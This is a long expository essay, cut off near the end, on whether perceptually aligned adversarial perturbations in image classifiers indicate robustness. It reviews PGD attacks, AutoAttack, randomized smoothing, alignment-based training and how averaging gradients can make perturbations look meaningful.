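# Do perceptually aligned adversarial perturbations show that a model is robust?

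## What adversarial perturbations are and when they count as perceptually aligned

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which score a picture for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker with access to the classifier can usually change its answer from "dog" to "car" with a perturbation too faint for people to notice. When magnified, the perturbation normally looks like static. With some classifiers, however, it looks like the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to choose. For example, a dog's muzzle may begin to appear in a picture of a cat. A perturbation is perceptually aligned if people recognize features of the target class or the original object in it.

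A classifier is robust if small changes to its input rarely fool it. Many researchers have taken aligned perturbations as a sign of robustness, but this inference is open to doubt because classifiers that combine several models or randomly transform their inputs also produce such perturbations.

### How an attack finds a perturbation

Most of the experiments use one of two sets of labeled images, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes, and researchers usually scale the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and a scaled ImageNet image is a list of 150,528.

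The attacker's main tool is the input gradient. A classifier's loss measures how far its scores are from the correct answer. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight of the network and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the loss changes with each number in the image. This gradient has the same shape as the image, so one can display it as a picture. A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following its input gradient toward a class makes the image look like that class to people.

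The attacker's changes must also be limited, because replacing the dog with a truck would make "truck" the correct answer. Ideally, the limit would allow every change that leaves a human observer's answer the same. Nobody can define that set rigorously, as Ganz, Kawar and Elad point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2023), so researchers instead cap the size of the change at ε, called the perturbation budget. Under the L∞ norm, no color value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

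Perturbation budgets are usually small. The public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) lets an attack change each color value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 under L∞, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. Its L∞ budget on ImageNet is 4/255, and its L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. These budgets come from earlier literature and are meant to be small enough that no perturbation within them changes the image's true label.

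In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class and raises the classifier's score for it.

The standard method for both is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for attack and defense alike. Under L∞, an untargeted attack repeats this update:

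xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, L the loss, ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image, and α the step size. The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. Each step computes the gradient at the current point, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every color value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid color range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. For example, a color value of 120 might be 123 after the random start. If its gradient stays positive, the value moves to 125, then 127, then 128, because the projection prevents it from reaching 129. A targeted attack works the same way but moves the image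 to lower the loss for the chosen class.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. No one can compute it exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers report the share that the model classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This figure is an upper bound because a better attack may cause more errors. Even using more steps of the same attack can lower it noticeably. When Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD, its accuracy was 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20.

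*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is still the standard test, to make the bound tighter and the figures comparable. Two of its four attacks are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and one uses no gradients and only queries the model. RobustBench runs them in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

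Gradient masking is a common cause of inflated robustness figures. It occurs when a defense's gradients don't point toward adversarial examples that exist nearby. In a simple case from Croce and Hein, a CIFAR-10 model produced scores so extreme that the computer rounded almost every entry of its input gradient to zero, so PGD had no useful gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and the robustness measured with the same attack was then much lower. Randomness can also mask gradients, because each run of the model gives a different gradient. This is one reason RobustBench admits only models that always return the same output for the same input. Models that don't meet its rules need an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defense.

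The defense with the best record is adversarial training. At each training step, the algorithm attacks the current network with PGD and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. This makes the network much more robust but less accurate on clean images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), an ordinary network, trained without a defense, correctly classified 92.20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% of images attacked at 8/255. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 79.57% of the clean images and 41.93% of the attacked ones. Results have improved a good deal since. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

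Two other techniques matter because they involve averaging or something close to it. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, or of several layers of one model, most simply by averaging their scores. Data augmentation applies random changes to inputs, such as noise, shifts or rescaling, during training, at prediction time or inside an attack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds a defense from both. Randomized smoothing classifies an image by the average prediction over many noisy copies of it, which gives a radius around the image within which the classification provably stays the same. Expectation over transformation is an attack that averages gradients over a model's random transformations to get a stable direction.

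### The first observations

Tsipras and colleagues noticed the alignment while comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They first displayed the input gradients, only clipping and rescaling the values for the screen. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones. The researchers then ran PGD from test images with a budget far above the one they had used in training. The attack produced noisy versions of the original images for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it produced images that people could often take for examples of another class.

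A year later, many of the same researchers used the effect to generate images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran targeted PGD on adversarially trained networks and obtained recognizable images of whichever class they chose. They used the same procedure to turn horses into zebras, fill in missing patches of photographs and convert hand-drawn sketches into realistic animals. Their ImageNet network generated images for a thousand classes, although it was only 45% accurate. In an ordinary network, by contrast, following the gradient of a class looks like adding noise to the picture, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

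People make all of these judgments by eye. Ganz and colleagues call alignment a qualitative trait. They note that it is hard to score partly because there are countless ways to make a picture look more like a cat, so there is no single correct gradient to compare with.

### Three observations that share a name

"Alignment" can refer to three different displays. They differ in where the attack starts and how far it may go.

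A large-budget attack, the usual test for aligned gradients, starts with a photograph and changes it heavily toward a target class. Researchers can also start from a blank or noisy image instead of a photograph and take gradient steps that raise the score of a class. The starting image may already contain some information about the class. Santurkar and colleagues drew theirs from a normal distribution fitted to pictures of the target class, so their starting images already had its typical colors and rough layout. A magnified small perturbation comes from an attack within an ordinary budget such as 8/255. The researcher subtracts the original image, shows "no change" as gray, and multiplies the difference until it is visible. At 8/255, multiplying by about 16 fills the whole brightness range.

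The budgets behind the early pictures show how far apart these displays are.

| Pictures | Norm | Training budget | Display budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 photographs | L∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 (about 32/255) | 8 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 photographs | L2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet photographs | L2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
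| Santurkar and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet photographs | L2 | 3.5 | 300 | 86 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 images from random starts | L2 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, ImageNet images from random starts | L2 | 3 | 40 | 13 |

(Restricted ImageNet merges related ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".)

Changing every one of an ImageNet image's 150,528 values by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 12. An L2 budget of 40 is more than three times that, and 300 is about 25 times. Two ImageNet-sized images of pure random noise are only about 158 apart in L2 distance, so a budget of 300 hardly restricts the attack. Tsipras and colleagues chose large budgets to get visible changes, and they note that changes of this size could alter the image's true class.

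A recognizable picture from a large-budget attack is therefore compatible with almost any robust accuracy at 8/255. Even if a noise-like change of 2/255 is enough to change a classifier's answer, a large-budget attack keeps raising the target's score after that point, and everything a viewer recognizes in the finished picture may come from the later steps. In their experiments on photographs, Santurkar and colleagues took 500 steps of length 1 to produce their pictures, and four such steps in one direction are enough to exceed the budget of 3.5 that they had used in training. Robust accuracy also depends on every perturbation within the budget, whereas the picture shows only the end of one path. This did no harm in the early papers, because the networks had been adversarially trained and the researchers did not need the pictures to establish robustness. It becomes a problem when someone uses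 a picture instead of measuring robust accuracy.

The connection is even weaker for an image grown from noise. The starting noise has no correct label for the attack to change, and there is no original photograph around which to search for errors. Growing images can expose a network's faults. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and raised an ordinary network's confidence in a class above 90%, while the images still looked like noise to people. But a recognizable result is evidence about a region of image space that may be far from any real photograph.

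Small perturbations, magnified for viewing, are more direct evidence about robustness because robust accuracy is measured at their original size. But magnification can reveal a dog's outline that no one would notice in the actual image, and one legible perturbation does not rule out an illegible one that works just as well. A single model can also produce both kinds. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, magnified perturbations at 8/255 and found that some were clearly interpretable, including one that turned a "cat" into a "dog", while others were not.

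### Three candidate explanations

Three main explanations are possible when an attack on a classifier produces something people can recognize, and more than one may apply to the same classifier.

The model may be robust. If faint, noise-like perturbations no longer change its answer, an attack can succeed only by altering the features the model relies on, which may be ones people also use, such as stripes or the shape of an ear.

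Averaging may instead have removed noise from the attack. The gradients of several networks, or of one network on several noisy copies of an image, have a part in common and a part unique to each. Averaging keeps the common part and cancels much of the rest. This makes the perturbation look cleaner, even if a small change can still fool the classifier.

Finally, the attack may have changed what the image shows. If people now see a dog in the perturbed picture of a cat, then "dog" is a reasonable answer, and the classifier may not have made a mistake.

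## The case that aligned perturbations are evidence of robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the robustness explanation the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis: "A model whose adversarial attacks typically look human-interpretable will ..." They took it as a working assumption and designed a defense around it. They concluded that their results support the hypothesis but that the link needs more study.

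### What the argument needs

The argument for the hypothesis is that attacks on robust classifiers produce features that people recognize, while attacks on ordinary networks produce noise. So if attacks on a new classifier produce recognizable features, the classifier is probably robust.

Besides the correlation, there is a reason to expect aligned perturbations to indicate robustness. An attack follows the input gradient, the direction that changes the classifier's scores fastest for a given L2 length. If a faint, noise-like pattern could fool the classifier, the gradient should point largely along that pattern and the attack should look like noise. An attack that produces a dog's muzzle suggests that no such pattern exists. Ganz and colleagues compare the classifier with people, who can describe which features of a cat would have to change before they would call it a dog, and who aren't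 misled by changes to anything else. A classifier whose gradients pick out the same features should be hard to fool for the same reason.

One problem is that "ordinary" and "non-robust" do not mean the same thing. If ordinary networks never show alignment, then a classifier that shows it is not an ordinary network. It could still be a failed defense, an ensemble of fragile networks, or a network with very little adversarial training. The strength of the evidence depends on how often classifiers like these show alignment too:

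P(robust | aligned) = r·a / ( r·a + (1 − r)·b )

Here r is the share of candidate classifiers that are robust, a is the share of robust ones that show alignment, and b is the share of non-robust ones that show it. Suppose one new defense in ten is robust and every robust one shows alignment. If 1% of the non-robust defenses also show it, seeing alignment raises the probability of robustness from 10% to 92%, but if half of them do, the probability rises only to 18%. We can learn little about b from the early pictures, because they compare robust classifiers with undefended networks and not with failed defenses. Whether undefended networks show alignment also depends on the attack, since Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves got recognizable images from ordinary classifiers after adding noise, shifts and several resolutions to the attack.

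The other problem is that the fastest direction may be fast enough to be dangerous, whatever it looks like. Let m be the gap between the score of the correct class and the score of its closest rival, and let g be the gradient of that gap. To a first approximation, the smallest L2 change that closes the gap has length

m / ‖g‖₂

This formula doesn't depend on the direction of g. With a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 10, a change of length 0.2 is enough to flip the decision, well inside the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. With a gradient of length 1, the attacker needs a change of about 2. Both gradients could look exactly like a dog, but in the first case a very faint dog-like perturbation would fool the classifier. Adding the same function of the image to every class score can also change how the scores' gradients look, but it leaves every prediction, and therefore the model's robustness,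 unchanged.

### Smoothed classifiers

The first pictures all came from adversarially trained networks, so alignment could have been a side effect of training on perturbed images. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by a different route. They used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which had learned ImageNet from images with added Gaussian noise and without adversarial training. With this base network's output written as f, the smoothed classifier is:

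f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The main experiment used a noise level σ of 0.5, with color values scaled from 0 to 1. On an image of 150,528 values, this noise has a typical L2 length of about 194, almost five times the attack's budget of 40.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the attack estimates its gradient. At each step Kaur and colleagues used 20 noise samples, computed the gradient of the target class's raw score zₜ at each noisy copy, and followed the mean:

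(1/20) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ zₜ(x + ηᵢ)

After 300 steps of length 0.7, the images had coherent features of the target class, much like those from an adversarially trained network with the same budget, while attacking the ordinary network only added grain. Images that Kaur and colleagues generated from random starts also resembled their classes but often lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish", for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. With the noise level σ at 1.0, the attack tended to produce a single instance of the target class, while at 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the picture.

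Smoothing is a good test case because its robustness is provable. If the smoothed classifier gives its top class a score of p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation shorter than

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can change its answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this radius is about 0.64. So the experiment is good evidence that a classifier can be robust and show alignment without any adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues claim no more than that alignment may be a general property of robust classifiers. They don't claim that every classifier with alignment is robust.

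The smoothed classifier's alignment is much harder to explain. Smoothing makes a classifier robust, but it also makes the attacker average gradients over noisy copies, and averaging alone might make the image look cleaner. The ordinary network in the comparison had neither. Kaur and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which would be to attack an ordinary network with the same averaging over 20 noisy copies. They showed the ordinary network only at a noise level of zero.

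Two tests in their appendix bear on this, though neither settles it. In one, they varied the number of noise samples per step from 1 to 75. Using more than 20 made little difference, and using only one gave slightly less developed pictures (a terrier had fewer ears). Averaging could still explain the single-sample result, because the attack takes 300 steps, and if each step draws fresh noise, the finished perturbation adds up 300 noisy gradients. In the other test, they replaced the base network with one trained by SmoothAdv, which adversarially trains the smoothed classifier and gives it much higher provable accuracy. The pictures looked about the same. That fits the averaging explanation, but it would also fit if pictures stop improving once a classifier is moderately robust.

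Networks that involve no averaging over noise give cleaner evidence. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier and Mamalet, 2022) studied networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, which directly limits the effect of a small perturbation. Their input gradients had little noise, were concentrated on the important parts of the image and agreed well with human explanations on ImageNet. Moving an image along the gradient to the decision boundary made it look more like the other class. The networks were also trained with a special loss from optimal transport theory, so the limit on the output may not be the only cause of these results.

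Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used a simpler method, training an ImageNet network on unattacked images with a penalty on the size of its input gradient. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, this network had a robust accuracy of 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for an adversarially trained network and zero for an ordinary one. The gradients of both the penalized and the adversarially trained networks looked like the input image. The perturbations from a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 did too, though a little less clearly. Unlike the early pictures, these perturbations stayed within the budget of the robustness test.

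Robust classifiers therefore tend to show alignment, however they became robust. This tendency may have limits. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) links alignment to off-manifold robustness, meaning resistance to changes that lead away from natural images, and does not find alignment in excessively robust models.

### Alignment with little robustness

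Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, studied networks of intermediate robustness. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with ten-step PGD.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
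| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

All four adversarially trained networks had input gradients that matched the image well. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the attack's budget to 32/255, the perturbed cats looked like dogs, the frogs like deer and the trucks like cars, even for the network trained at 1/255. Under ten steps of PGD at the standard budget of 8/255, that network's accuracy was only 4.53%, and its true robust accuracy is probably lower because ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack.

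If "robust" means robust at 8/255, this network is not robust but still shows alignment. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it is far more robust than an ordinary network, with 34% accuracy at 4/255 where the ordinary network has almost none. That seems right, and it supports the weaker claim that, for a single adversarially trained network, alignment suggests some robustness at some budget. But someone testing a new defense wants to know its accuracy at a particular budget, and the pictures didn't distinguish a network with 4.5% accuracy from one with 47%.

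### Training a network to have aligned gradients

All of these experiments start with a robust or partly robust classifier and look for alignment. Ganz and colleagues went the other way. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without showing them any perturbed images, and then measured how robust the networks had become. Their loss adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy:

L = L_CE( f(x), y ) + λ · Σₜ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f(x)ₜ , g(x, t) ) ]

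The sum runs over all classes t. For each class, the second term compares the gradient of that class's score with a target gradient g(x, t), which should point from the image x toward something that looks like class t. The term is 0 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The constant λ sets the weight of alignment relative to ordinary accuracy.

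There is no correct gradient to copy, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them subtract the current image x from a representative of the target class t: an arbitrary training image of the class, the mean of all its training images, or the image nearest to x from a limited set of that class. For the fourth, they used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step and so learns which direction of change makes a noisy image more probable. They computed this direction for images of class t and for images in general, then took the difference, which by Bayes' rule is the direction that makes the label t more probable. This works only at a medium noise level. With too little noise the two estimates are almost identical, and with too much the difference has little to do with the image.

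A toy example illustrates why this could make a network robust. Ganz and colleagues placed points of two classes along a straight line in the plane and trained a small network to classify them. With ordinary training, the network classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran close to the line, so small steps off the line changed its predictions and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Training with nearest-neighbor target gradients, which point along the line, moved the boundary away from the points, and accuracy under the same attack was 75.5%.

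On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They checked for alignment by eye, using large-budget targeted attacks, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 L2, 0.5 | ResNet-18 L∞, 8/255 | ViT clean | ViT L2, 0.5 | ViT L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
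| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Aligned to one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Aligned to class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Aligned to nearest neighbor | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
| Aligned to diffusion gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |
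| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

The diffusion gradients raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from zero to 55% under L2, close to what adversarial training achieved. Raising λ made the alignment more visible and the networks more robust. The effect also appeared in other architectures and on other datasets, though it was smaller on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, robust accuracy rose from 2.37% to 25.21% under L2 and from zero to 5.50% under L∞.

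In some comparisons the method beat adversarial training, but those results owe as much to the weakness of the baseline as to the method. Adversarial training works poorly for vision transformers trained from scratch, and it needs a lot of data. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment to diffusion gradients gave 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training.

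Ganz and colleagues also added the alignment term to existing methods. With L2 adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by 0.91 points against L2 attacks and by 3.89 points against L∞ attacks. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that they ran with L∞ attacks, it raised robust accuracy by 2.24 points against L∞ attacks and by 5.25 points against L2 attacks. In both cases the gain was larger against the kind of attack not used in training. They trained each model only once with the term and once without, so the 0.91-point gain may be due to chance.

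The robustness is probably real. A loss that reshapes gradients could in principle mask them, but AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and these networks contain no randomness that could interfere with its gradient-based attacks. Ganz and colleagues also ran seven other attacks, including blurring, loss of contrast and salt-and-pepper noise. The diffusion-aligned network did better than the L2 adversarially trained one against five of the seven. They did not design an attack specifically for their method.

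So training for alignment can produce robustness. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. But it doesn't show that alignment implies robustness regardless of its source. Their procedure changes a network's weights so that its gradients point in sensible directions at every training image. Averaging the gradients of several fragile networks can make perturbations look more aligned without changing any weights, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

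The transformer results show that the inference can fail even for networks trained this way. Ganz and colleagues judged the transformer's gradients to be more aligned after training with each of the three simpler target gradients than after ordinary training. These transformers had some robustness under L2, with robust accuracy of around 14 or 15%, but their robust accuracy at 8/255, the most common measure, was at most 0.21%.

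### Direction or size

It is also unclear whether alignment made these networks robust. Ganz and colleagues stress that their loss penalizes the direction of the gradients and not their length, and a gradient ten times longer does leave the cosine term unchanged. But training can shorten gradients even when no term in the loss penalizes their length, and they report no measurements of gradient length. Shorter gradients could therefore explain some or most of the robustness.

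Alignment may be partly a symptom of whatever keeps a network's input gradients small, since small gradients and robustness go together closely. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two ImageNet transformers with the same architecture. The sum of the absolute values of the input gradient averaged 3,892 in the ordinary network and 37 in the adversarially trained one. Within the adversarially trained network, the sum averaged 11 for images on which the PGD attack failed and 76 for those on which it succeeded. Training with their gradient penalty also produced aligned gradients, although nothing in the penalty concerns appearance.

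They also ran the closest thing to a follow-up of the Ganz experiment, this time on full ImageNet. For each image they computed an edge map, which has high values where brightness or color changes sharply, and trained the network so that the gradients of its class scores pointed in the same direction as the map. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 35.02%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. They take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. Their loss doesn't penalize gradient size either, but their tables of gradient sizes don't include this network, so the same doubt applies.

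The edge map is the same whichever class the gradient belongs to, so a network can gain robustness without learning gradients that look like the target class. The Ganz results also hint at this, since gradients that pointed toward one arbitrary picture per class were enough for 46.63% under L2. The gain may come from something simpler than meaning, such as gradients that vary smoothly from pixel to pixel. Training toward equally smooth patterns that mean nothing to people would test this, but neither group reports trying it.

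Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured one form of alignment, the correlation between gradient size and edge strength across an image. It was −0.45 for the ordinary network and +0.56 for the adversarially trained one, so it distinguishes those two well. But the network trained on edge maps had the highest correlation, +0.61, although its robust accuracy was 21 points below the adversarially trained network's.

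One failed attempt by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is a more direct counterexample. They trained a network to match the size of its gradient at each pixel to the image's edge map, ignoring the gradient's sign. The training succeeded and the gradients looked like the image, but their signs flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next, and the network was not robust. This counts against judging a network's robustness by a picture of its gradient. They did not report what happens when an attack follows these gradients toward a class, and a large-budget attack might still have exposed the problem.

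### Later criticism and support

Satkiewicz (2024) argues in *Towards White Box Deep Learning* that alignment does not imply robustness, because a model can be inherently interpretable but not robust. The argument rests on a network with about 5,000 parameters that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. "Interpretable" here means that people can understand the network's learned features, which is not quite the same as recognizing something in an adversarial perturbation. The objection is reasonable, but such a small, specialized network is weak evidence about the classifiers in the other experiments.

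Nobody appears to have repeated the Ganz experiment in 2025 or 2026. Some recent work supports the better-established direction of the link, that robustness leads to recognizable features. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that use a face classifier and an image generator to reconstruct faces from the training data. They tested 13 kinds of model, including undefended, adversarially trained and privacy-protected ones. With the standard attack and scoring, a formula based on a model's clean and robust accuracy predicted reconstruction success poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317 (1 would be a perfect fit). The pseudo-R² rose to 0.740 when Smith and colleagues adapted the attack and scored the faces with an adversarially trained classifier.

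The match rate depended heavily on which classifier did the scoring. For one adversarially trained model, an ordinary classifier matched 43.0% of the reconstructed faces to the right person, while an adversarially trained classifier matched 90.1% of the same images. The generator produces realistic faces whatever classifier is under attack, so realism alone is not evidence of robustness here. The face must also belong to the right person, and whether it seems to depends on who or what is judging.

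## Why averaging over models or noise makes perturbations look meaningful

Averaging gradients keeps what they share and cancels much of the rest, so it can bring out recognizable features whether or not the classifier is robust. An idealized model shows how much averaging this takes and how much robustness comes with it.

### An idealized model

Take N networks that learned from the same images but started from different random weights. An attacker wants to raise the target class's score above the correct one's. For a given image, suppose that the gradient of this score difference in network i is

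gᵢ = s + nᵢ

Here s is the shared part, which is the same in every network, and nᵢ is noise specific to network i. Assume that the noise terms are independent, average out to zero, and each have squared length ν². In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors like these are almost at right angles to one another and to s, so their squared lengths add up. The average gradient ḡ therefore consists of s plus a remainder whose squared length is about ν²/N:

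‖ḡ‖² ≈ ‖s‖² + ν²/N

cos(ḡ, s) ≈ 1 / √( 1 + ν²/(N‖s‖²) )

The cosine is 1 if the average points exactly along s and 0 if the two are at right angles. Real gradients don't divide this neatly, and the independence assumption is too strong, but this simplified model shows how perturbations can look meaningful even when they don't come from a robust classifier.

Suppose s has length 1 and ν² = 99. Each single gradient then has length 10, and the shared part makes up 1% of its squared length. Let the correct class lead by 2 points. The last column uses the first-order estimate m/‖g‖₂ for the smallest L2 change that closes a gap of m.

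| Networks averaged | Cosine with s | Length of average gradient | Change that fools the averaged classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.42 |
| 2,700 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.96 |

A single network's gradient would look like static even if s were a perfect drawing of a dog. In the average of 100 networks' gradients, the drawing would make up half of the squared length, and with 2,700 networks it would make up 96%.

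An L∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, but averaging has a similar effect. If the entries of s are all the same size and the noise is Gaussian, a single network's gradient has the same sign as s at only 54% of the color values. Averaging over ten networks raises this to 62%, over 100 to 84%, and over 2,700 to practically 100%.

### Averaging the attack or the classifier

An attacker can compute a perturbation against each network separately, average the perturbations and add the result to the photograph. The picture improves as in the cosine column, but the networks are unchanged and each still fails under a perturbation of length 0.20.

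A defender can instead average the networks' scores to make a new classifier. Its gradient is ḡ, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. This gradient is shorter than a single network's, so if the gap stays the same, fooling the new classifier takes a larger change. Averaging predictions therefore makes the classifier somewhat more robust, as well as making its perturbations look cleaner.

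Averaging N networks can shorten the gradient by at most a factor of √N, so an ensemble of ten can at most roughly triple the necessary change. The necessary change also can't exceed m/‖s‖, which is 2 in the example, no matter how many networks the defender adds.

Multiplying every gradient by ten while leaving the gap at 2 would not change the pictures, because their appearance depends on the size of the noise relative to s. But robustness depends on the size of the whole gradient relative to the gap, so even an unlimited ensemble would then fail under a change of length 0.2. A picture of the perturbation normally does not show the gradient's size, because the attack scales its steps to the budget and the researcher scales the result for display.

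These distances are first-order estimates. A real attack recomputes the gradient as it moves and may find a shorter route.

### Correlated noise and unreadable shared parts

Networks with the same architecture and training data tend to make similar mistakes. If the noise in any two gradients has correlation ζ, the squared length of the remainder is

ν² · ( 1 + ζ(N − 1) ) / N

With more networks, this approaches ζν² instead of zero. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) derives the same factor for the variance of an ensemble's scores. If ζ is 0.1 in the example above, the cosine never rises above 0.30, so no number of correlated networks gives a cleaner picture than ten independent ones.

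In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) split real perturbations into a part shared across networks and a part specific to one network. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and attacked one of them. They estimated the shared direction by attacking the average of the other nine. The first network's perturbation had a component of length 0.386 along the shared direction and 1.319 at right angles to it. In squared length, the network-specific part was about 12 times as large as the shared part. The true ratio is probably lower, since nine networks give only a noisy estimate of the shared direction.

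Both parts worked as attacks. The shared part fooled the first network on 63.7% of images and five fresh networks on 59.5%. The network-specific part fooled the first network on 60.2% of images but the fresh networks on only 20.3%. The part that averaging removes is noise only in the sense that it usually fails to fool other networks, so a clean-looking average is no evidence that such perturbations have stopped working on the network they came from.

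He and colleagues also found a component specific to each architecture. The one for GoogLeNet, for example, fooled fresh GoogLeNets on 44.8% of images and networks of three other architectures on 26.2%. Averaging over an ensemble of GoogLeNets would keep this component, although there is no evidence that people would recognize anything in it.

Part of a perturbation can be common to all the networks and still mean nothing to people. If every network relies on the same faint texture, averaging will only make that texture clearer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that attacks transfer between networks to a surprising degree without a comparable effect on people, so at least some of what networks share must be meaningless to people. When averaging does produce a recognizable dog, the networks must have learned something dog-like in common, but each of them may still be fragile.

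### Averaging over noisy copies of an image

A single network can also supply the gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted clearer pictures of which pixels influence a classifier's decision. They noticed that the gradient at a pixel can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to people. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results:

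(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_c( x + ηᵢ ), with ηᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

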